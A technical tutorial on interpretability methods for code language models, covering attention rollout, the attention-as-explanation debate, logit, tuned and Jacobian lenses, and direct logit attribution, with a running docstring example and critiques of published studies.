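A head that attends to a comma may be reading the name before it, which an earlier head has copied to the comma's position. Attention rollout is meant to trace such routes by multiplying the weights along them. If the comma attends to `size` with weight 0.9 and the final `param` attends to the comma with weight 0.8, the route from `size` to `param` scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A token's total score is the sum of the scores of all routes from it.

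Rollout finds sources that a single attention map misses, but it has the same other problems. A sink in one layer passes its large weight on to the next, and a route through tiny value vectors counts as much as a route through large ones. Paltenghi and colleagues also add up the heads in each layer before multiplying, because rollout can't treat heads separately. A route then gets a high score even if the head in the later layer doesn't read the part of the vector that the head in the earlier layer wrote to.

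Like CP-LRP, rollout gives a token no credit for changing a head's attention weights. It also leaves out the MLP layers, which can amplify or erase a head's output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued over attention weights before applying them to large code models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. According to Paltenghi and colleagues, they found that the weights did not always agree with other explanation methods, and that one could construct different weights without changing the model's prediction.

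Disagreement between two methods does not show which is wrong, and gradient scores, for instance, have their own faults. The constructed weights are the stronger objection, because if two different sets of weights are compatible with the same prediction, a reader can't treat either set as the reason for it.

Such alternatives are easy to find in a transformer. If two positions have the same value vector, a head can swap their weights, say from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.8, and its output stays the same. More generally, new weights must meet $d_h + 1$ linear conditions to keep a head's output the same, one for each entry of the value vector and one because the weights must sum to 1. A prompt with more than $d_h + 1$ tokens therefore always has other solutions, and because softmax weights are never zero, a small enough step towards one keeps them all positive. CodeGPT has value vectors of 64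 numbers and reads up to 1,024 tokens, so the attention weights for the last token of a full input can change in at least $1{,}024 - 65 = 959$ independent directions without affecting the head's output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these constructions work on one prediction at a time. Paltenghi and colleagues credit them with showing that one is very unlikely to obtain a model whose weights consistently mislead. Their reply is also a fair answer to the algebra above. The alternative weights give the same output, but the model never computes them, because its queries and keys produce only one set of weights for each prompt. A head that attends to the next undocumented argument in a hundred different functions is stronger evidence than a single attention map.

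The reply defends the weights as a regular part of the model's computation. That makes them worth studying, but a head can follow a consistent pattern while moving a vector that later layers don't use. Paltenghi and colleagues also cite work in which residual connections, which transformers have by design, were among the methods that make it harder to construct misleading weights. These connections strengthen the link between a weight and a token by keeping the token's own information at its position, but they also let information bypass a head.

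### What researchers have found in code models

Pre-2025 attention studies of code models used models that are now well out of date, so their percentages are of historical interest. But their methodological mistakes are easy to repeat.

In *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models* (2022), Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati compared attention across categories of token. They trained CodeBERT and a related model, GraphCodeBERT, to describe functions in English, repair Java code and translate Java into C#. For each output token, they added up the attention weights on method names, variables, keywords and other categories, divided each total by the number of tokens in the category, and rescaled the results to sum to 100. When CodeBERT described Java functions, the method's name scored 39.4, while the category containing punctuation, constants and other remaining tokens scored 7.5.

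These scores are per token. Multiplying them by the study's own token counts gives a different picture, in which the method's name received roughly 7 percent of all the attention and the leftover tokens about 47 percent. Both measures are legitimate, but a reader who sees only the 39.4 could easily mistake it for a share of the total.

The study also concludes that the models do badly when they give too little attention to the important category, but its comparison of the two models doesn't fit this well. On Python functions, GraphCodeBERT had a higher attention score for the method's name than CodeBERT (54.2 against 46.2), but its descriptions had a much lower BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text (4.2 against 19.1). The vectors also came from an encoder that reads the whole function in both directions, so a weight on the method's name may have brought in information from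 anywhere in the body.

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma et al., 2024) found two faults in earlier comparisons of attention maps with syntax trees. Those studies counted only attention weights above 0.3, which leaves out more than 99.5 percent of the values. They also reported the heads with the best precision, the share of strong links that match the syntax tree. In CodeBERT, such heads often attend mostly to the next token, which nearly always belongs to the same piece of syntax, so they reach high precision while missing most other relations.

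The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.05 and chose heads by a score that also counts the relations a head misses. In models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, the attention maps then contained 30 to 40 percent of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations, which connect variables whose values depend on each other. The lower threshold is an improvement, but no fixed threshold suits every prompt. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token 0.1 in a 10-token prompt and 0.025 in a 40-token prompt, so its weights exceed the threshold only in the shorter prompt.

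Anand and colleagues also argue that the models fail to encode relations between keywords and identifiers. In one CodeBERT head, `if` attends to `is` but not to `ignore` in the line `if ignore is None`. But this head is in layer 9, and earlier layers may already have copied information about `ignore` to `is`. The study's separate test on internal vectors supports this doubt. Using CodeT5's final vectors, the researchers correctly classified 86 percent of the keyword-identifier pairs that belonged to the same piece of syntax and 80 percent of those that did not. A lack of attention between two tokens in an attention map is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't encode their relation.

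In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo searched LLaMA 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B for heads that, at a variable, give their highest weight to the variable's declared type. One head in Pythia, for instance, links `x` to `int`. A head qualified only if it did this in every example of generated Python, Java and Go code. The three languages declare types differently, so a head that always attends a fixed number of positions back should fail this test.

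The study also tested what information the heads move. Small classifiers trained on the heads' outputs identified the variable's type with perfect accuracy, and they remained accurate on programming languages they had not been trained on. Disabling the heads made similar classifiers trained on the residual stream less accurate. These results are much better evidence than an attention map alone that the heads move type information, but they don't show whether the model uses that information to predict the next name.

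### Comparisons with programmers

Several studies have compared models' attention with programmers', in the hope that a model with similar attention also works in a similar way. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* used the English descriptions of 1,138 Python tasks. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential, about 7 of the 30 in each description. The researchers then ranked the words using twelve methods, all of which they call "model attention". Six used attention weights, four used gradients, and two removed or replaced words.

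For the five top-ranked tokens, average agreement with the programmers, measured by F1, was 24 to 33 percent for attention weights, about 38 percent for gradients and 46 percent for replacing words with a language model's suggestions. Picking 5 of 30 words at random would score about 20 percent. An analyst's choice of layer can greatly change how closely the same model appears to agree with programmers. Attention during code generation scored 9 percent in CodeGen's first layer and 27 percent in its last, but 41 percent in InCoder's first layer and 38 percent in its last.

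The researchers also used the word-replacement scores to examine 211 wrong solutions by CodeGen and GPT-4, and judged that the scores could explain 27 percent of the errors. In one task, the function had to match an `a` followed by zero or more `b`s, but CodeGen wrote code that requires at least one `b`. None of the top-scoring words came from "followed by zero or more". This is suggestive, but the analysis covered only wrong solutions, so it can't show whether the models neglect important words just as often when they write correct ones.

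In another study, 22 students saw CodeGen's top ten words according to three methods and said that SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by deleting words, matched their own attention best. But SHAP had matched the two programmers' marks less well than gradients did for the same model and number of words (41 percent compared with 49). So "human attention" isn't a single standard, even for a short English description.

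Paltenghi and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 25 developers as they answered questions about short programs, such as what a function returns for a given input. They put the same questions to CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J. How long developers looked at each part of the code correlated only weakly with the model's attention to that part: 0.22 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J.

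Attention weights gave better results when used to predict where a developer would look next. Follow-up attention, the measure used for this, compares the positions that attend to one token in one layer with the positions that attend to another token in the next layer. If the two sets are similar, it counts the tokens as connected. The three lines most strongly connected to the developer's current position overlapped by 47 percent with the three that the developer tended to look at next. Predictions based on another developer's session reached an overlap of 42.3 percent.

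This may well be useful in an editor that suggests which line to read next, but it is much less informative about how the model answers the questions. The first pair of layers did especially well on its own, and the researchers suggest that the tokens' embeddings alone might contain enough information. Agreement also had no consistent relation to success. For InCoder, it was higher when the model and developer were both right than when both were wrong, but CodeGen and GPT-J showed no significant difference.

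Faithfulness concerns the link between a table and the model's output, and comparing the table with programmers doesn't test that link. A display that copied a programmer's marks would agree with that programmer perfectly, whichever model it was meant to explain. In the eye-tracking study, even a rule that always recommended nearby lines, without using a model or the lines' content, predicted developers' next steps better than a rule that recommended lines containing the same token.

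A programmer's disagreement with a table can equally be a sign that the table is right. If the model completes the running example by counting the `:param` markers, a faithful table should give those markers high scores, but a programmer would probably call the table wrong.

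## Building and reading a logit-lens table

The logit lens decodes a vector from the middle of the network with the model's own output matrix. It partly shows what the vector contains after an attention head has moved information into it, which an attention map doesn't show. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 with a study of GPT-2. Applying the lens at every layer produces a table in which a name seems to emerge step by step, although some of the steps may be artefacts of the lens.

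### Computing a cell

Each cell of the table belongs to one layer and one position. The analyst fills it in as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual-stream vector $x_t^l$ at position $t$ after layer $l$.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales a vector before it reaches the output matrix.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix $W_U$ to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
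4. Apply softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
5. Record the top token and its probability, along with the rank and probability of the name under study.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the lens:

$$\text{Lens}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(x)\, W_U\big)$$

A single run of the model produces the vectors for every cell. The last layer's row must match the model's real output, so comparing the two is a useful check on the analyst's code. They can differ because some libraries return the last vector already normalised, and step 2 then normalises it again.

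*LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) provides a ready-made tool for newer models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, that saves vectors at four points in each layer. One of these vectors is the output of the MLP alone. Decoding it shows what the MLP adds to the residual stream, whereas a logit-lens table should show everything the stream holds at that point.

### A table for the running prompt

The table below shows what the vector at the final `param` of the unfinished docstring decodes to. The eight-layer model and all the numbers are invented.

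| After layer | Top token | Its probability | Probability of `files` | Rank of `files` | Logit of `files` minus `last` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | `param` | 0.31 | 0.00001 | 9,400 | −0.4 |
| 2 | `eter` | 0.15 | 0.00003 | 2,300 | −0.3 |
| 4 | `name` | 0.09 | 0.004 | 38 | 0.2 |
| 5 | `size` | 0.24 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | `last` | 0.41 | 0.33 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 7 | `files` | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.7 |
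| 8 | `files` | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.0 |

The first row shows the current token, which is all that the vector contains before the first layer. After layer 2 the top token is `eter`, which would complete the word "parameter" and can be predicted from the current token alone. `name` could follow `:param` in many docstrings. From layer 5 on, the top tokens are argument names, first one that the docstring has already covered and then the two that remain.

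The table suggests, but does not establish, that the model collects the argument names, rules out `size`, and then picks the earlier of the other two. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found a similar sequence in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026), using a trained version of the lens. On multiple-choice questions, the valid answers A to D reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, and later layers changed their order. The researchers also copied vectors from one task into another to find the layer at which the output began to follow the copied task. This layer agreed with the lens for three of four models but not for Llama3-8B, partly because the lens gave a high rank to "neutral", which was not a permitted answer.

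The running example would need a similar experiment, because the table shows that `size` was the top token after layer 5, but not that any later layer used this to rule it out.

### The current token and the next one

Many displays show all positions at once, with the input tokens along the top. The next table does this for part of the line `:param size: pattern design`, again with invented entries.

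| | At `param` | At `size` | At the colon after `size` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token that comes next | `size` | `:` | `pattern` |
| Top token after layer 1 | `param` | `size` | `:` |
| Top token after layer 4 | `name` | `:` | `the` |
| Top token after layer 8 | `size` | `:` | `the` |

The token `size` appears in two of the decoded cells. The one at the lower left is a correct prediction, made one position before the name. The one under the heading "At `size`" is only the input token, which the first layer has left largely unchanged. A reader who forgets the one-position offset would mistake the second for a correct prediction in layer 1.

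In some models, many cells in a logit-lens table show the input token as the top prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens can pick up what remains of the input token's embedding, especially when a model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens.

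A table should mark every cell whose top token equals the input token. In code, the same token sometimes occurs twice in a row, as closing brackets do, so the top token in a marked cell may be left over from the input, a prediction of the next token, or both.

### Rank, probability and logit difference

Lincroft and colleagues note that the usual display prints the top token and one number per cell, which may be a probability, a rank or an entropy. For a predicted name, the choice of number affects which changes are visible. Between layers 2 and 4 of the invented table, `files` moves from rank 2,300 to rank 38, but its probability rises only from almost zero to 0.004. Between layers 7 and 8, its rank stays at 1 while its probability rises from 0.62 to 0.70.

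A token's rank also depends on what else is in the vocabulary. Versions of `files` with a capital letter or without the leading space can take several of the ranks above it, though few programmers would consider them alternative names.

The logit difference between the name and its foil avoids this problem, and swapping the two names in the definition tests it for bias. After the swap, `last` is the next undocumented argument. If the difference after layer 5 is still 0.2, the lens is biased towards the word `files` at that layer. If the difference after layer 7 changes from 0.7 to, say, −0.5, the vector there reflects the order of the arguments.

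### Names of several subtokens

The lens scores single tokens, so the choice between `max_len` and `max_size` appears only in the column where `max` is the input.

*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of whether language models keep representing an answer after they give in to a majority, searched intermediate vectors for names, such as those of universities. It looked up the first token of each informative word in a name and kept the best rank among those tokens. It also removed tokens that two competing names shared. This step is essential for code, where it would remove `max` from the comparison of `max_len` with `max_size`. Taking the best of several ranks favours names with more words, so the foil should have the same number of words as the name it is compared with.

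The tokens of a name may also emerge at different depths. Gupta and colleagues tracked factual answers, such as "New York City", that the 32-layer model Pythia-6.9B got right. In three-token answers, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

"City" is easy to predict after "New York", but the later subtokens of an identifier may not be. Several names in a file can begin with `max`, and the second subtoken is then the difficult one to predict.

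### Why early layers decode badly

Training never requires the output matrix to decode an intermediate vector. Belrose and colleagues point out that the logit lens in effect replaces everything the later layers add with zero. Zero is a poor substitute if those layers always add roughly the same vector, because the model can come to depend on that constant part.

The same information can also lie along different directions at different depths. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the vectors' components across layers and found that it differed more between layers that were further apart. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduced two components with such large values that they dominated the comparison. A token may rank highly in the lens output only because of a component like these.

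They also measured how far the lens favours some tokens over others. For each layer, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the discrepancy was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the tokens the model predicts get, on a geometric average, one sixteenth of the probability they should have. On the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

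This bias undermines the description of such tables as an "evolution of belief", which *Agentic Large Language Models* uses. Belrose and colleagues argue that a rational observer's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction. If the lens always gives a name too little probability at layer 10, the later rise is predictable and need not come from anything in the prompt.

Some models are much harder to decode with the logit lens than others. On one example text, it produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how language models choose between writing systems, restricts its analysis to the last ten layers for this reason and treats the results as signs of what one can decode, not as direct evidence of cause. In a table about names, it is better to leave out unreadable rows than to guess at what they mean.

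### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects each layer's vector before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x) = \text{Lens}(A_l\, x + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix $A_l$ maps the directions used at layer $l$ to those the output matrix uses. Training fits both and leaves the model unchanged.

Let $p(w)$ be the probability that the model finally gives to token $w$, and $q_l(w)$ the probability that the lens gives it at layer $l$. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average of

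$$D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_l) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q_l(w)}$$

Suppose the model's final probabilities are 0.7 for `files` and 0.3 for `last`. A lens that assigns 0.5 to each has a loss of 0.08, while one that assigns 0.1 to `files` and 0.9 to `last` has a loss of 1.03.

The training target is the model's own output, not the token that comes next in the text. If the model is wrong, the lens should predict the same mistake. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning things about the text that the model has not learned. They trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

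A lens can often be reused: one trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it. This is encouraging for code models built on a general base model, but Belrose and colleagues did not test that case, so a reused lens should at least be checked on code before anyone relies on it.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it may exploit any regularity that helps, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose that in the training files an argument called `size` usually precedes one called `dtype`. The lens could learn to predict `dtype` from a vector that encodes only that the docstring has just covered `size`, before any head has attended to the definition. The table would then show `dtype` as a candidate even though the model itself never represented it as one.

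Belrose and colleagues addressed part of this concern by finding the directions that most influence the tuned lens and removing them from the model's vectors. These directions also tended to influence the model's output unusually strongly. This supports the lens in general but doesn't validate any individual cell in the table.

### Comparing the two lenses layer by layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied both lenses to GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives the percentage of positions at which each lens ranked the correct next token first. Balogh numbers the model's 12 layers from 0 to 11.

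| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 17.0 | 24.6 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 2.9 |
| 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 0.0 |

The tuned lens is more accurate than the logit lens at every layer except the last, where the two are the same by definition. The gap is largest in the middle of the network. With both lenses, accuracy rises most steeply from about layer 7, so either would lead an analyst to a similar conclusion about where the prediction forms. They may differ on a single name, since at layer 6 the tuned lens is right at nearly twice as many positions.

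The tuned lens's higher accuracy does not prove that it represents early layers more faithfully. Gupta and colleagues examined whether it favours frequent tokens because these dominate its training. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 percent of its top predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final ones. The logit lens's early predictions were mostly rare tokens. The researchers think this is because it fails to decode these layers, and most of the vocabulary consists of rare tokens.

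The researchers ran two checks on the tuned lens. The average probability it gave each token closely matched the model's final output, so it did not overstate frequent tokens overall. They then trained a new lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its normal weight in the loss, but "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. They conclude that the early vectors do contain guesses based on word frequency.

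The second check makes the training imbalance an unlikely cause, but a frequent token in an early row may still mean only that the tuned lens extracted nothing specific from the vector. If a vector contained no useful information, the lens would do best by outputting the average distribution every time, with a frequent token at the top. That output would also pass the first check. In a table for code, the early rows are likely to contain line breaks, brackets and commas, which provide little information about the name.

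### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a lens based on cause and effect rather than on training to match the output. It estimates how a small change in a vector would, on average, change the vectors at the end of the network. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a companion post, *A global workspace in language models*, on 6 July 2026.

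A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry states how much one component of a final vector changes when one component of an earlier vector changes slightly. The method averages these tables over positions, over all later positions that the change can affect, and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^l} \right], \qquad \text{JLens}_l(x) = \text{Lens}(J_l\, x)$$

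The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_l$ leaves the vector unchanged. For example, suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers, and its output matrix scores `files` by the first number and `last` by the second. If the later layers usually turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, the logit lens ranks `files` highest for the vector $(1, 0)$, while the Jacobian lens ranks `last` highest.

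The average includes later positions, so the result lists words that the vector tends to make more likely, either immediately or later, rather than predicting the next token. At `size` in the docstring, for instance, the lens might show `files` even though a colon comes next. The average also covers other prompts, so a high score for `files` does not show that the vector affected the probability of `files` in this prompt.

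Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence containing the word "crookedly". At the token "ook", the logit lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then switched in the last few layers to "edly", the rest of the word. The output contained no fruit, so a lens trained to match the output would have been unlikely to show one. The researchers report that the tuned lens tends to show the final output at earlier layers, and they find it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

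In an intervention experiment, the model was asked to think of a sport. Replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it name rugby. Across 14 categories, such replacements brought the new item into the top five outputs in 88 percent of trials. This is better evidence than a readable table, although naming a sport on request differs from choosing a function argument.

The method's results were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic version covers only words that are single tokens, a limit that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also stresses. Reconstructing a vector from a small set of word directions never captured more than 10 percent of the variance.

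A single average may also fit some vectors badly, because the true derivatives depend on the prompt and position. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which looks for hidden behaviours added by fine-tuning, sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, computes one average per cluster and combines the averages with weights. Something similar might help with files that mix docstrings and code, but the study doesn't test this.

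### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium did not confirm the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. The test fitted the Jacobian lens on 30 sequences, far fewer than the original 1,000 prompts. It then used 60 other sequences to measure how highly each lens ranked, at each layer, the token the model was about to predict. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, it did better by only one rank (221 against 220). Refitting the lens for the small model on 150 sequences did not change the outcome.

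The test favours the logit lens, since the Jacobian lens does not aim specifically at the next token. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on each of the five tokens after that, which is harder to explain. The small samples may be part of the reason, but *Silent Dissent* fitted its main lens for a Gemma model on just 100 sequences, so it is not clear how many are needed.

GPT-2 is an unusual test case because the logit lens already works reasonably well on it, as Belrose and colleagues observe. The Jacobian lens's failure on GPT-2 doesn't refute results from much larger models, and the explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Still, one can't assume the Jacobian lens is better for a given code model without comparing it with the logit lens.

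A good rank in an early row can come mainly from how common a token is. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector, which adds a constant to each token's score. These constants had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing them worsened the logit lens's typical rank for the right token at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992.

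### The first correct layer

To compare thousands of predictions, researchers often reduce each column of a lens table to one number, the first correct layer. That layer can be the first at which the lens ranks the right token first, or the one from which the token stays first through the final layer. The two definitions give different results when the right token reaches first place and then loses it, as these invented cases for a six-layer model show.

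| Layers at which the right token is first | First time | From then on |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | None |

In Balogh's figures for the tuned lens, 46.9 percent of the tokens ranked first at some layer, but only 39.0 percent did so at the last. At least 7.9 percent of all tokens were therefore right at some layer and wrong at the last, or about one in six of those that were ever right, so a first hit in an early layer should not be treated as the model's final prediction.

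### Keywords before names?

The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on User and Language Defined Elements* (Mekkes, 2023) used this measure to test whether a code model needs more layers to predict names than the fixed parts of a language. It applied a tuned lens to PolyCoder, a model with 400 million parameters and 24 layers, on about 200,000 predictions in each of six programming languages. On average, predictions were correct from about layer 6 for keywords, operators and syntax, and from about layer 8 for user-defined tokens. The gap was consistent across languages, including Kotlin and Julia, which were not in the model's training data.

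PolyCoder is now an old and very small model, so the layer numbers are of historical interest. The comparison is still worth examining because it would be easy to repeat on a newer model.

Under this definition, a prediction has a first correct layer only if it is correct at the last layer. The average of 8 therefore covers only the names that PolyCoder predicted correctly. If the model failed more often on names than on syntax, as one would expect, the gap understates how much harder names are. Mekkes left out failed predictions because there is no way to know how many more layers they would have needed.

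The categories are also broader than their names. After removing whitespace, Mekkes counted every token that was not a keyword, operator or syntax element as user-defined. That includes library names such as `print`, which thousands of files share, and would include words inside strings. In the other category, keywords made up only 11 to 22 percent of the tokens, so its average mostly describes brackets and operators.

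Each fragment of a name also counts separately. If `max` settles at layer 10 and `_len` at layer 4, their average is 7, but the whole name `max_len` isn't settled until layer 10. Names with many fragments that settle early could make the gap look smaller than it is.

Frequency could have the opposite effect. Suppose an early layer of the lens outputs an opening bracket whenever it has little information. When a bracket does come next and the later layers agree, the bracket gets a very early first correct layer. This is a serious possibility because Gupta and colleagues found that, in English, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20.

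To separate the effect of a token's frequency from that of its type, one would compare names and keywords that occur equally often. Mekkes did this for one pair, `else` and `start`, and reports a difference, but a single pair can't show whether names and keywords differ in general. Mekkes also removed all comments and docstrings from the code, so the thesis has no evidence about prompts like the running example.

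### Depth and accuracy in CodeGen

A companion thesis, *A Cross-Lingual Evaluation of CodeGen's Performance in Code Completion* (Keeler, 2023), examined whether tokens that rank first at an earlier layer are also predicted more accurately. It used a 20-layer CodeGen model with 350 million parameters. The average depth was between 5.5 and 6.1 for all six languages, and accuracy ranged from 86 to 92 percent. In Java, the token `s` always ranked first at layer 0, but `Column` did so only at layers 12 to 14.

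The contrast between those two tokens makes sense because a plural `s` often follows from the preceding subtoken alone, but predicting `Column` usually requires knowing what the program is about. This difference also shows why an average over all tokens describes names poorly.

Keeler found a weak correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between a token's average depth and its accuracy. A positive value is surprising because it suggests that the model was more accurate on tokens it first predicted correctly in later layers. The formula for average depth may be responsible. Taken literally, it adds up the first correct layers and divides by all occurrences of the token, including those that the model never got right. If a token occurs ten times and the model predicts it correctly five times, always from layer 12, its average depth is 6, whereas dividing by the five correct occurrences would give 12. The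 formula thus lowers the average depth of difficult tokens, which would push the correlation upwards.

The thesis also suggests that CodeGen might do better with one layer fewer, since accuracy dropped at the last layer. But the tuned lens adds a trained matrix to each earlier layer, and deleting the last layer alone would not give the model that matrix.

### Programming concepts in Llama models

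In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to test whether models go through English or another programming language when they translate code. They studied CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 32 layers, on 42 translation directions between seven languages, with four worked examples in the prompt. They avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the final prediction might erase the intermediate content they were looking for.

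In the first half of the layers, all the tracked tokens had probabilities near zero. From about layer 15, English words and programming keywords rose sharply in probability and at first overtook the expected token, which ranked first at the end. In one translation from Java to Rust, the correct output was the two dots that Rust uses for a range, but the middle layers decoded to words such as `range`, `until` and `interval`. None of these words is a keyword in either language.

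This example suggests that the vector contains the idea of a range before it contains the notation. The overall comparison is less clear because it is between whole categories of words and one expected token. At each position, up to ten decoded tokens could add to the score for English, but only one could be the expected token.

Names make the categories harder to interpret. Kargaran and colleagues point out that many of the expected tokens were variable names, symbols or numbers, which usually fall outside the keyword lists. Names such as `files`, `size` and `last` are also ordinary English words, so the row with `size` at the top of the invented table could count as English even though `size` might be another candidate for the argument. To study names, one would add a category for all identifiers already in the prompt and check it before the English list.

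### What newer studies of names measure

Recent research on variable names has also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise one property from a model's vectors. A probe can test for a property even if the vocabulary has no single word for it. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tested for eleven roles that a variable can play, such as holding the largest value so far or recording whether something is true. On 4,238 matched pairs of variables in four languages, the probes reached an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

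A lens table could miss such a role. For a variable called `result` that holds a running maximum, the lens might show `result`, `max` or nothing recognisable. Gurnee and colleagues report a comparable case in English, in which their model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the Jacobian lens only when they asked the model to name the part of speech.

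Results on programming languages show a similar contrast between probes and the logit lens. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), probes identified a program's language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of three models. When Kargaran and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama models, programming keywords had hardly any probability before the middle of the network. The studies used different models and prompts, so they don't directly compare the two methods, but their results are consistent with Lincroft and colleagues' warning that a vector can contain information that doesn't decode to a top-ranked token.

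## Dividing a prediction among layers and heads

A logit-lens table can show that `files` overtakes `last` between two layers, but not which attention heads or MLP layers caused the change. Direct logit attribution divides the final logit among these components. It takes one run of the model and one dot product per component, and the parts add up to the logit. However, a component's part can differ greatly from the effect of removing that component.

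### Deriving the sum

The last vector at the final `param` is the embedding $e$ plus the output $o_c$ of every head and MLP layer $c$:

$$x^L = e + \sum_c o_c$$

The final normalisation divides this vector by a scale $\sigma$ and multiplies each entry by a learned number from a vector $\gamma$. (Some models first subtract the mean of the entries, which the analyst can do for each component separately.) The scale depends on all the components together and can't be divided among them, so the method takes $\sigma$ from the actual run and treats it as a constant. The logit difference between the name $w$ and its foil $f$ is then a sum of dot products:

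$$z_w - z_f = e \cdot d + \sum_c o_c \cdot d, \qquad d = \frac{\gamma \odot (u_w - u_f)}{\sigma}$$

Here $u_w$ and $u_f$ are the two tokens' columns in the output matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A learned constant in the normalisation, if present, adds one more term. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) explains a single token without a foil by subtracting the average column from the token's own, which removes any shift that all the logits share.

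Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the logit of `files` comes from the first and the logit of `last` from the second, and the embedding adds nothing. Three components output the vectors below. Their sum has a root mean square of 5, which is the scale.

| Component | Vector | Part of the logit of `files` | Part of the logit of `last` | Part of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, −4) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
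| Head B | (1, 3) | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| MLP layer | (2, 2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Total** | (7, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The MLP layer raises both names equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. According to the table, the difference without head A would be −0.4. The real model would also rescale the smaller vector (3, 5), which gives −0.49, so holding the scale fixed introduces a small error.

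The method is "direct" in that it credits a component only for what it adds to the logit itself, not for information it passes to later components. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that extends a path from node to node or outputs an abort signal. When the last step of the path was invalid, the abort logit was 29.0, with 29.6 coming from the MLP layer and −0.7 from everything before it. Swapping the previous node to make the step valid cut the MLP's contribution to 1.5 and hardly changed the rest. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so the information about the previous node must have reached it through attention, which received almost no credit. In the running example, a head that brings information about `size` to the final `param` for a later head to use could also score about zero.

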